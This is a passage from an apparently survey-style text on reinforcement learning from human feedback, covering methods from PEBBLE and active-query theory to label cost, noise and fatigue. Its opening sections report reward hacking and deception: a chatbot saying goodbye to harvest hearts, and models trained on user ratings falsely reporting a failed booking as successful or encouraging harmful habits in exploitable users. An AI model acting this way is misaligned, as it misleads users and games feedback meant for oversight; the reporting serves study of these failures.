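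People gave hearts mainly in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. They often gave one as a friendly way to say goodbye. They rarely gave one for a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns much more about ending a warm conversation than about practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

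Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on about a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. This is reward hacking again, even though the helpfulness and safety models trained by paid labelers were supposed to limit it.

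The test also shows why such feedback requires a large user base. An increase of 9.7% means about 1,097 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. A smaller company with 10,000 prompts per version would have received about ten hearts for each version and could not have detected the difference.

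Users also react before they know how things turn out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would find out at the airport, long after giving the thumbs-up.

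In another test, the model played a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in real products. They do suggest that a company cannot rely on good feedback from most users to prevent it, since the model can treat each group differently.

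### Faces and brain signals

People have to choose to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and most don't bother. Facial expressions and brain activity would provide a reaction from everyone. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a neural network trained on the faces of people watching an agent perform badly. The network could then use live reactions to improve the agent's policy and evaluate the movements of a robot arm, a task it had not been trained on.

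*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews methods that take feedback from the brain's automatic response when a person notices an error. The person doesn't have to press anything but must still watch the agent.

These signals are hard to read. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people to watch or steer a simulated robot arm and two game characters while a headband measured blood flow at the front of the brain. Software that tried to tell good behaviour from bad reached an average F1 score of 67%. F1 combines two kinds of error, so a program would score 67% if, for example, a third of its "bad" verdicts were wrong and it missed a third of the bad behaviour. The score fell to 46% when the software had to distinguish three levels of performance. Calibrating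 the software on a little data from the individual raised the two scores by 17% and 41%, but this requires a session with each new user. Blood flow also takes five to seven seconds to respond, longer than the Bowling teachers took to press a key.

Even so, a weak signal can be useful. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used such recordings to train a simulated robot arm to pick up and place a cube. The arm learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of Q, but adding the signal to the reward made almost no difference. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added electrical signals from the scalp to a robot arm's reward. With the best of five weights on the signal, the arm's success rate rose from 22% to 37%, but with the largest weight it fell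 to 14%. Results within each setting varied by more than these differences, so some of the apparent gain may be luck.

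## Asking fewer questions: PEBBLE and a theorem by Kong and Yang

Cursor and Meta can collect reactions from millions of users, but a researcher training a robot usually has one teacher or a few contractors. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to learn more from each of a teacher's answers. Their simulated robots learned to walk and run from about 1,400 comparisons between clips. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions the number of questions need not grow with the complexity of the environment.

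### How PEBBLE saves answers

Christiano and colleagues' system wasted answers in two ways. At the start the agent moved at random, so the teacher had to compare one meaningless twitch with another. Later, the learning algorithm needed a constant supply of new experience, and the teacher had to keep answering while the agent collected it. PEBBLE works in three steps, and repeats the second and third:

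1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback.
2. The teacher compares pairs of clips whose outcome the reward model finds hard to predict, and a program retrains the model on the answers.
3. The program uses the new model to rescore everything the agent has done so far, and the agent learns from all of it.

During exploration, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

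reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest situation in memory)

If that distance is 1, the reward is 0, and if it is 3, the reward is 1.1. The agent therefore learns to move in varied ways, so even the first questions the teacher gets show behaviour worth judging.

In the second step, the program calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for each of many candidate pairs. If the model predicts a 50% chance of the first clip being preferred, the entropy is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can convey. At 90% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. The program asks about the pairs with the highest entropy.

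The third step makes it possible to reuse old experience. Each stored step carries the reward the model originally gave it, which may be out of date. Suppose the reward model first gives the cleaning robot 0.5 for crossing the rug, and the teacher's later answers lower this to −1. Without rescoring, the robot would keep learning from hundreds of stored steps marked 0.5. Rescoring requires computation but no human time.

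### How many answers PEBBLE needed

The number of comparisons varied greatly between tasks. The last column of the table assumes 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, as in the 2017 experiments.

| Task | Teacher | Comparisons allowed | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running, three simulated robots | Program | 400 to 1,400 | 20 minutes to 1.9 hours |
| Four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door | Program | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2 to 14 hours |
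| Opening a drawer; sweeping a puck into a hole | Program | 25,000 to 50,000 | 21 to 69 hours |
| Swinging a pole on a cart; a backflip | Researcher | 50 each | 2.5 to 4 minutes each |
| Waving a leg; walking on both legs | Researcher | 200 each | 10 to 17 minutes each |

With 1,400 comparisons, the walking and running robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward function. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons, but it did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Kong and Yang say PEBBLE uses hundreds to thousands of queries for about a million steps. That is accurate for walking, but the hardest arm tasks had budgets of tens of thousands of queries.

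The results in the first three rows come from a simulated teacher that never makes a mistake. The human teachers were the researchers, who spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught the backflip with 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017, but they did not run the older method on the same robot, so other differences may explain part of the gap. A two-legged robot trained on a standard but flawed reward function earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons taught it to use both.

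The teacher still has to be available during training. For two of the robots, a budget of 1,400 questions meant ten sessions of 140 questions, one every 20,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues tested parts of the method on a four-legged robot to find out which steps mattered. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice on this robot and on most of the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones. These mixed results fit the disappointing results for question selection in 2017. Making better use of the agent's own experience was a more dependable way to reduce the number of questions.

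### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested PEBBLE with six simulated teachers, five of them imperfect:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often errs when the clips are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
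| Skipping | Refuses to judge if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour |
| Tying | Declares a tie if the clips are nearly equal |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

Agents often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. Contractors in the Atari experiments made mistakes almost as often as these teachers, so PEBBLE's results with a perfect teacher probably understate how many answers it would need from ordinary people. The 2017 remedy, which assumes that some answers are random, helped only slightly when Lee and colleagues tried it on a walking robot with 500 queries. Later researchers designed methods specifically for noisy preferences, including *RIME* (2024), which uses the same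 kinds of simulated teacher.

Ties and skipped questions did no such damage. On the four-legged robot, agents learned better from teachers who could tie or skip than from the perfect teacher, who had to pick a winner even when the difference was trivial. The tying teacher called a tie when the difference between two clips was within 10% of what the current policy earned in an average clip. If the average was 25 points, the teacher called a tie between any two clips within 2.5 points of each other.

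Choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than choosing at random, yet the agents trained on them still did better. A program can label a tie instantly, but a person may have to watch two similar clips several times. If uncertain pairs take twice as long to judge, a method that halves the number of questions saves no time, and experiments with simulated teachers cannot show this.

### Crowd workers instead of programs

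In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulated teacher with about 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. They first measured the workers' accuracy against expert labels for 300 clips of a driving task, a left turn across traffic. Some workers saw only a description of the task. Others also saw five worked examples, and a third setup also discarded labels from workers who did badly on questions with known answers. Each addition raised accuracy significantly, and with both, the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time. This is far above the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers, but experts had to write the examples and label the test clips, and a left turn has clearer standards than a written answer.

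The researchers then collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games and trained agents on existing recordings of play:

| Game | True reward | Simulated teacher | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Crowd labels gave the higher average in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. In three driving tasks, agents succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with simulated labels and 70% with a reward function that combined eight factors.

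The results for simulated robots were less consistent. On nine sets of recordings of walking, running and hopping, one learning algorithm scored 73.3 with crowd labels and 73.7 with simulated ones. Another scored 51.9 with crowd labels and 74.8 with simulated ones, but when the researchers gave it a different type of reward model, it scored 71.8 with crowd labels and 63.3 with simulated ones. Which labels give better results can thus depend on the learning algorithm and the reward model.

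These experiments show that ordinary people can supply usable comparisons. They do not test how much human feedback PEBBLE saves, because the agents learned from fixed recordings instead of exploring. Yuan and colleagues also note that in many environments random questions do about as well as carefully chosen ones.

### Asking when progress stalls

A program can choose when to ask instead of which pairs to ask about. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which a robot asks for the right action only if its performance has worsened or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must wait between requests, and it stops asking when it has used up its budget of requests.

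They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube:

| When the robot asks | Success | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as many queries as constant asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at any moment. They argue that SPARQ's advantage is a steadier rate of questions, which would tire a person less. Their paper describes no human participants, so the effect on fatigue is untested. A person would also have to stay available in case the robot got stuck.

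### Kong and Yang's method

PEBBLE's designers showed that their method worked on particular tasks. Kong and Yang, who presented their theorem at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, wanted a guarantee. Their method also begins with exploration:

1. The agent explores without feedback and stores every situation it meets and every action it takes.
2. A program makes a list of stored actions to ask about.
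3. The teacher marks each action on the list as good or bad.
4. The program works out a reward function from the answers and uses the stored experience to plan a policy.

The method saves questions in the second step. The program considers a large set of rules for how the teacher might answer. It looks for two rules that nearly agree on everything already on the list but disagree as much as possible about some other stored action, and adds that action to the list. Suppose one rule for the cleaning robot is "the rug is bad" and another is "the left half of the room is bad", and the rug lies in the left half. Both rules give the same answer about the rug, so the program asks about bare floor on the left, where they differ.

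The program chooses questions based only on where the rules could disagree, so it can finish the list before the teacher starts answering. The teacher can then answer everything in one sitting, whereas PEBBLE needs the teacher to come back for each session.

### The bound on the number of questions

Three quantities determine how many questions are enough:

number of questions ≈ H × D² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in one attempt at the task. D measures the complexity of the set of possible rules. It is the larger of two numbers, and the more important one here is the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still surprise someone who knew all the earlier ones. If every rule is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as distance to the dock and whether the wheels are on the rug, ten well-chosen answers without errors would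 settle all the weights, so D is about 10.

The noise margin, Δ, measures how far the teacher's answers are from coin flips. If the teacher is right at least 80% of the time about every action, Δ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

For a task with 20 steps and ten features, H × D² is 20 × 100 = 2,000. Kong and Yang often quote the bound in this short form because they treat the margin as a constant. Including it makes a large difference:

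| Teacher's accuracy | Δ | H × D² / Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | about 9,900 |
| 80% | 0.3 | about 22,000 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 200,000 |

At five seconds each, 22,000 answers would take 31 hours. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures show how the number of questions grows but are not forecasts. In Kong and Yang's simulation, H was 2, D about 5 and Δ 0.05, so the formula gives 20,000. But the program needed only about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best possible return, and about 200 when it chose them at random. The teacher was again a program.

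### Why accuracy and environment drop out

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs more reward signals as the required accuracy rises. In Kong and Yang's theorem, higher accuracy requires more exploration but no more questions, because every action is either good or bad. Suppose the teacher would call an action good 80% of the time. If the program estimates 62%, it is off by 18 points but still rounds to the right answer, "good". Once all its estimates are within the margin, the learned reward function is exactly right on the stored actions, and further questions about them would add nothing. Any remaining error comes from the agent's limited knowledge of its surroundings. Halving that error takes about four times as many exploratory attempts, none of which involve the teacher.

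The number of questions doesn't depend on the environment's complexity, for a similar reason. A room with more furniture or slippery patches takes longer to explore, but if the teacher's opinion still depends on the same ten features, the same number of questions will be enough to learn it. The agent can also explore once for several tasks, with a new list of questions for each.

### What the theorem assumes

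The theorem assumes binary rewards. Kong and Yang extend it to graded rewards with a bound of the same form, but grading shrinks the margin. With two levels, good and bad, the margin can approach 0.5. With eleven levels, from 0 to 10, the average answer is at most half a level, or 0.05 of the whole scale, from a boundary between levels. Because the bound contains 1/Δ², this tenfold reduction alone makes it 100 times as large.

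The theorem also requires the teacher to judge single actions, but in the experiments on walking robots, PEBBLE learned more from longer clips than from single steps.

The true rule must be one of the rules the program considers. If the teacher also cares about not waking the cat and no feature represents the cat, the program can complete its list, fit the teacher's answers as well as possible and still learn the wrong task.

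The theorem assumes that errors are independent and that, for every action, the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. Repeated questions then average out mistakes, but they cannot correct an illusion that evaluators share, such as the robot hand in OpenAI's experiment that only appeared to grasp an object. The assumptions also fail when teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, as in the dog-training study.

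Some actions are borderline. Kong and Yang also analyse a milder condition, which allows actions to be arbitrarily close to a coin flip as long as they are rare. The bound then again depends on the required accuracy and on the environment. Even in the most favourable case, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16.

Finally, the agent must explore thoroughly. For a room with 100 squares, four possible moves and 20 steps per attempt, the theorem's formula gives 384 million attempts to find a policy within one good action of the best, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The real number should be far smaller, but a physical robot cannot make even a small fraction of that many attempts. Exploring without feedback is also dangerous near a staircase.

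This last assumption explains why asking all the questions in one batch can work here, although it failed in the 2017 experiments. Kong and Yang's exploration has already covered every situation the final policy might reach, whereas the early clips in 2017 came from untrained agents.

### Neural networks

Kong and Yang list several sets of rules with limited complexity, including weighted sums and polynomials of bounded degree. The list does not include neural networks, which nearly every system in this field uses. A flexible network can match all the earlier answers and still predict almost anything for a new situation, so the series of possible surprises can be extremely long.

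PEBBLE's reward model had three layers of 256 units, with about 131,000 connections between those layers alone. If D were that large, the bound for a 20-step task would be more than 300 billion questions, whereas PEBBLE succeeded with 1,400. That is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but the bound does not explain PEBBLE's success. Kong and Yang call their work a theoretical validation of such experiments, but it is better evidence for the general plan of exploring first and asking questions where predictions disagree than for any particular number of questions. They leave tests with deep reinforcement learning to future work.

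### Theory for comparisons

Most systems ask the teacher to compare behaviours rather than label each one good or bad. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed how to convert these comparisons into rewards that an ordinary learning algorithm can use. When the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, a program checks whether all plausible reward functions give it roughly the same value. If they do, the program uses that value. Otherwise it asks the teacher several times to compare the behaviour with a fixed reference, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the share of comparisons the behaviour wins into a reward.

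The number of questions again depends on the square of the reward functions' complexity and does not grow with the amount of practice the algorithm needs. It grows with the required accuracy, because the program now has to learn how large the rewards are. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair ten times will probably remember the first answer.

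Wang and colleagues also proved that a perfectly consistent teacher can make the best policy impossible to identify. Suppose a safe route always brings the cleaning robot to its dock slowly, while a risky route brings it there quickly half the time and leaves it stuck the other half. A quick arrival is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth 0. If a slow arrival is worth 0.9, the safe route is better, and if it is worth 0.1, the risky one is. A perfect teacher ranks quick above slow and slow above stuck in both cases, so the program can't tell them apart, however many comparisons it receives. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer slow to stuck 71% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. The program can infer the size of the difference from the teacher's mistakes, but only if it knows how mistakes depend on reward. Wang and colleagues proved that having just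 two candidate formulas for this relationship can leave the best policy undetermined.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated exploration from questioning, as Kong and Yang had done, so that teachers would not have to wait while the agent collected new experience. The number of comparisons in their guarantee does not depend on how the environment behaves, but it quadruples when the permitted error halves. It also grows exponentially with the largest total reward an attempt can earn, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives nearly the same probabilities for different large gaps in reward. The teacher picks the better of two attempts 99.3% of the time if they differ by 5 points and 99.8% if they differ by 6, and distinguishing these rates takes a great many answers. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions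 can avoid this exponential growth, because one action usually changes the total much less.

Other theorists have studied programs that decide during training whether to ask. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) describes one that requests a comparison only when it is very uncertain of the answer. The paper proves that this program achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between the number of questions and the reward lost while learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), an earlier guarantee of this type depended on the number of possible actions, which limits its practical use because every answer a language model could give counts as an action.

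### Limits on any method

The results so far give a number of questions that is enough, while lower bounds give the minimum that any method must ask. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the fact that a comparison conveys at most one bit. Since 100 options can be ordered in 100! ways, identifying the right order takes 525 bits, and therefore at least 525 comparisons. If the teacher is right only 80% of the time, each answer conveys at most 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 1,900.

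Choosing questions well brings a program much closer to this minimum. According to the paper, ranking K options takes on the order of K² log K comparisons if the pairs are random and K log K if they are well chosen, so with 100 options careful choice could reduce the number by a factor of about 100. The answers must be immediate, because each question depends on the last answer, and reliable, because the program skips any comparison it can deduce from earlier ones. Companies that send large batches of pairs to contractors get neither immediate nor reliable answers.

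Choosing comparisons cleverly cannot remove the limit. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) proves a lower bound for programs that choose each comparison based on all previous answers. The bound depends on the problem's number of dimensions and on how random the answers are.

A different limit applies when good behaviour is rare. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that, in the worst case, a learner needs exponentially many samples because its starting policy almost never produces the best action. If a language model gives the best answer once in a million attempts, a labeler comparing its answers two at a time would read about 500,000 pairs, on average, before seeing it.

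## Why these cases needed so much human effort

PEBBLE and the theorems about active querying show how to reduce the number of questions, but human effort also includes the time per label and the time spent watching. The table below lists all three for the seven cases. Cobot represents feedback from ordinary use, because there are no label counts for Cursor or ChatGPT. A dash marks a missing figure.

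| Case | Kind of feedback | Labels | Time per label | Watching time | Skill required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER in Tetris | Approval and disapproval | – | – | About 15 minutes | Judging a move | 66 lines per game by the third game |
| Clips, 2017 | Comparisons | 900 for the backflip, 5,500 per Atari game | 3 to 5 seconds | None apart from the clips | Telling which clip is better | Repeated backflips; substantial learning in most games |
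| Blocking in Pong | Interventions | About 20,000 judgments, including 120 blocks | 0.8 seconds | 4.4 hours, already counted as labels | Recognising danger | No catastrophes |
| HIL-SERL | Demonstrations and takeovers | 20 to 30 demonstrations for most skills; takeovers – | – | 1 to 6 hours per skill | Steering a robot | 100 successes in 100 tests of each skill |
| InstructGPT | Written examples and rankings | About 13,000 examples and 33,000 rankings | – | None | Careful reading and writing | Labelers preferred it to a model over 100 times larger |
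| Cobot | Rewards and punishments from users | 3,171 | – | None beyond ordinary use | None | Learned the tastes of its most active users |
| PEBBLE, walking and running | Comparisons by a simulated teacher | 400 to 1,400 | None; 3 to 5 seconds assumed for a person | None | Telling which clip is better | Matched training on the true reward with 1,400 labels |

The number of labels is a poor measure of total effort. HIL-SERL operators recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations for most skills but stayed with the robot for hours, while the 900 comparisons for the backflip took less than an hour.

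### How little one answer conveys

A choice between two clips conveys at most 1 bit of information. Allowing ties raises the limit to about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). A five-point rating can convey up to 2.32 bits, and a full ranking of nine written answers can convey up to about 18.5 bits.

In the Atari experiments of 2017, the reward model had to learn what good play looks like on the screen from 5,500 human answers, with ties allowed. Even if every answer had been correct and impossible to predict, together they would have conveyed about 8,700 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes, which is less than a page of plain text.

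Real answers convey less, because people make mistakes. If a labeler is right with probability p, a two-way choice conveys at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The agreement between InstructGPT's labelers suggests that p was about 84%, which gives 0.37 bits. At that rate it takes at least 2.7 comparisons to match one from a perfect labeler.

Predictable answers also convey less information. In the virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 93% of the requested answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. At those rates, a requested answer conveys at most 0.37 bits and a volunteered one at most 0.76. The average of 5.24 volunteered answers per person could therefore convey up to 4.0 bits, compared with up to 3.4 bits for the 9.22 requested ones.

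White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a teacher comparing two clips can say which is better but not that both are bad, as they often are early in training.

Demonstrations can convey much more information. If a robot chooses among nine movements ten times a second, a ten-second demonstration contains 100 choices and could convey up to 317 bits, though the true figure is lower because each movement makes the next one easier to predict. But not everyone can demonstrate. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of people with paralysis, who cannot show an exoskeleton how to walk but can compare two ways of walking.

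Another approach is to collect many simple judgments at once. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed the agent's possible situations on a map where the teacher could label whole regions. On some simple simulated robot tasks, this produced much better agents for the same labelling time.

### Which action the feedback refers to

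The TAMER experiments show this problem most clearly, because some teachers pressed a key seconds after the action they meant to judge. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) adds that a signal may refer to one situation or a whole sequence of them.

Teachers can find the good and bad moments themselves, but each label then takes more work. The contractor who judged imagined clips for Rahtz and colleagues spent ten hours doing this by drawing curves, which Kaufmann and colleagues call "reward sketching".

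Pinpointing errors does not always help much. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had people mark the wrong words in machine translations and used the marks to improve the translation program. Human marks worked better than random ones, so their position carried some information. But the program did only slightly worse when each sentence's marks were replaced with a single score for the whole sentence.

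### Labels that go out of date

Distribution shift also added to the human effort in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 of the 5,500 Atari answers, so 2,500 were no longer in use by the end of a run. At three to five seconds each, those 2,500 answers had taken two to three and a half hours to give.

Labels last longer when they describe something that stays the same as the agent improves, such as the forbidden zone in Pong.

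### Watching for rare failures

In Pong, the overseers judged 166 steps for every catastrophe. Because nearly every answer was "safe", each judgment conveyed only about 0.05 bits of information on average, and all 20,000 together conveyed about 1,060. In principle, 1,060 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions could convey as much in 53 to 88 minutes, at three to five seconds each, instead of 4.4 hours. But nobody knew in advance which steps would be dangerous. Once the agent attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 steps, a judgment conveyed about 0.0002 bits.

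*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that constant attention is mentally demanding and can be unrealistic to expect of people. It proposes letting them advise mainly at the start, at regular intervals or mainly near the end. The computer can also repeat a person's last piece of advice while the situation stays the same, such as pushing right for as long as a pole is falling to the right. These schedules suit ordinary advice, but they are unsafe where a rare danger could arise while nobody is watching.

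### Mistakes, disagreement and fatigue

InstructGPT is the clearest case of disagreement, but people disagree even about simple robot movements. In a test from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated attempts by two simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards, and some used more levels of the scale than others. Agents trained on their ratings performed slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

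How much error a system can tolerate depends on the task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), four people trained a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, using 48 comparisons per policy. Results held up fairly well when a person's answers matched the true reward at least 75% of the time, and declined below that. This threshold is a rough estimate because only four people took part.

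More feedback does not necessarily make up for poor feedback. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often an agent received advice and how consistently good the advice was. Consistency made a large difference, while frequency made very little. When the advice was poor, giving more of it slightly reduced the agent's reward.

Fatigue is harder to establish. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could mean that they are tired or that the agent has improved.

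More direct evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. *PREFAB* (2026) compared two ways for players to label their own emotions during a recorded game. They labelled either the whole recording continuously or selected clips after watching short previews. The selected clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, but with the previews the work could take up to 136% of the recording's length. Even so, one participant ranked continuous labelling worst because it was so tiring. Others said it left them no time to organise their thoughts. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that a method with breaks can feel easier even when it takes longer.

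### Material that takes longer to judge

Reddit summaries took far longer to compare than Atari clips, and robot behaviour can also be slow to judge. In *FARPLS* (2024), people compared 115 pairs of recordings of a robot picking up and placing objects. Sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions and a survey, so each pair took at most 47 to 63 seconds on average.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a task that took even longer. Annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At those speeds, the 60 pairs would take between 1.8 and 7 hours. One unusually quick annotator was a professional reader, and excluding their ratings changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points. Experience may therefore shorten the work, but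 experienced readers are harder to find.

### Learning each task from scratch

PEBBLE was the clearest example of a system that learns each task from scratch. It needed tens of thousands of answers to learn to open a drawer, and none of them helped it learn to open a door. HIL-SERL also trained each skill separately, which took an average of two hours per skill. InstructGPT, by contrast, started from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and 33,000 rankings improved its responses to many kinds of request at once.

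Hejna and Sadigh tried to reuse what a reward model had learned from earlier tasks. They used meta-learning, which prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly. They looked for settings from which a few small adjustments would give good predictions on any of the earlier tasks, whereas ordinary training looks for the settings that best predict the answers already collected. When a new task began, they started the model from these settings and adjusted it to fit the teacher's first answers. After each later batch, they went back to the same settings and adjusted the model again, using all the answers so far.

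The method nearly always succeeded on almost all of six new robot-arm tasks, using a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE's largest budgets allowed. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same small number of answers. At four seconds per answer, cutting a budget of 50,000 answers to 2,500 would reduce the time needed from about 56 hours to under 3.

The preparation, however, used 1.5 million simulated labels: 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten earlier tasks. A person would need almost 1,700 hours to give that many. Transfer saves 47,500 labels per new task, so it would take 32 new tasks to save as many labels as the preparation used. The simulated labels took no human time because the earlier tasks already had reward functions. Transfer therefore saves effort mainly when related tasks already have reward functions or labels.

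Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method with an expert user who trained four policies at once, two with the new method and two with PEBBLE. Answering the questions and training between answers took from 22 minutes to about an hour per task. The new method learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door, which a robot can shut by slamming its arm into it. Training on earlier tasks had made the new method more likely to grasp the handle first. Experience from other tasks can lead a robot to a more complicated solution than it needs.

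*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also used earlier tasks to reduce the number of comparisons. Its method for choosing questions allows for wrong answers. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest another form of transfer, in which an agent reuses an expert's estimates of future reward in similar tasks.

### How the causes combine

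The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose a perfect teacher could train an agent with 200 comparisons at four seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total. If only 84% of the answers are right, the agent needs at least 2.7 times as many comparisons. If the policy changes so much that the teacher has to start again three times, that number quadruples. If each comparison also takes a minute instead of four seconds, the time grows another 15-fold, to at least 36 hours.

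Asking people fewer questions can make each one harder to answer. A program can do this by asking only about pairs of behaviors for which it finds a person's preference hard to predict, but Hejna and Sadigh found that people often couldn't tell the two behaviors apart. So they let users skip questions and added more randomly chosen pairs, giving up some theoretical efficiency to get questions that people could answer.

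A correction or demonstration conveys more than a thumbs-up, but it also demands more of the teacher, who must know what to do and often has to pay attention throughout. Signals from ordinary use need no special skill or attention, but collecting 100,000 heart reactions took about 100 million messages from Meta's chatbot.

### The same teacher, different feedback

The fairest way to compare kinds of feedback is to have the same people give each kind, preferably for the same length of time. White and colleagues did this with 20 people who were new to the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds and showed one of three simulated robots.

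Participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparisons more demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. Ratings trained agents as well as comparisons did on one task and as well or better on another. On the third, a backflip, the researchers judged the best result from ratings to be closer to what they wanted.

In this experiment, participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. A comparison requires watching two clips, so they gave about 8.5 comparisons or 14 ratings a minute. Each answer conveyed at most 1 bit, so ratings could supply more information per minute. Their advantage may also depend on how many levels the scale has. When one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight levels, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

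The time saved by comparing items instead of rating them varies with the material. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took an average of 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 to rate them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which timed eight people, found no significant difference between comparing captions and rating them, since comparing roughly doubles the reading. Comparisons seem to save the most time when a person can take in both options quickly but would struggle to score either one.

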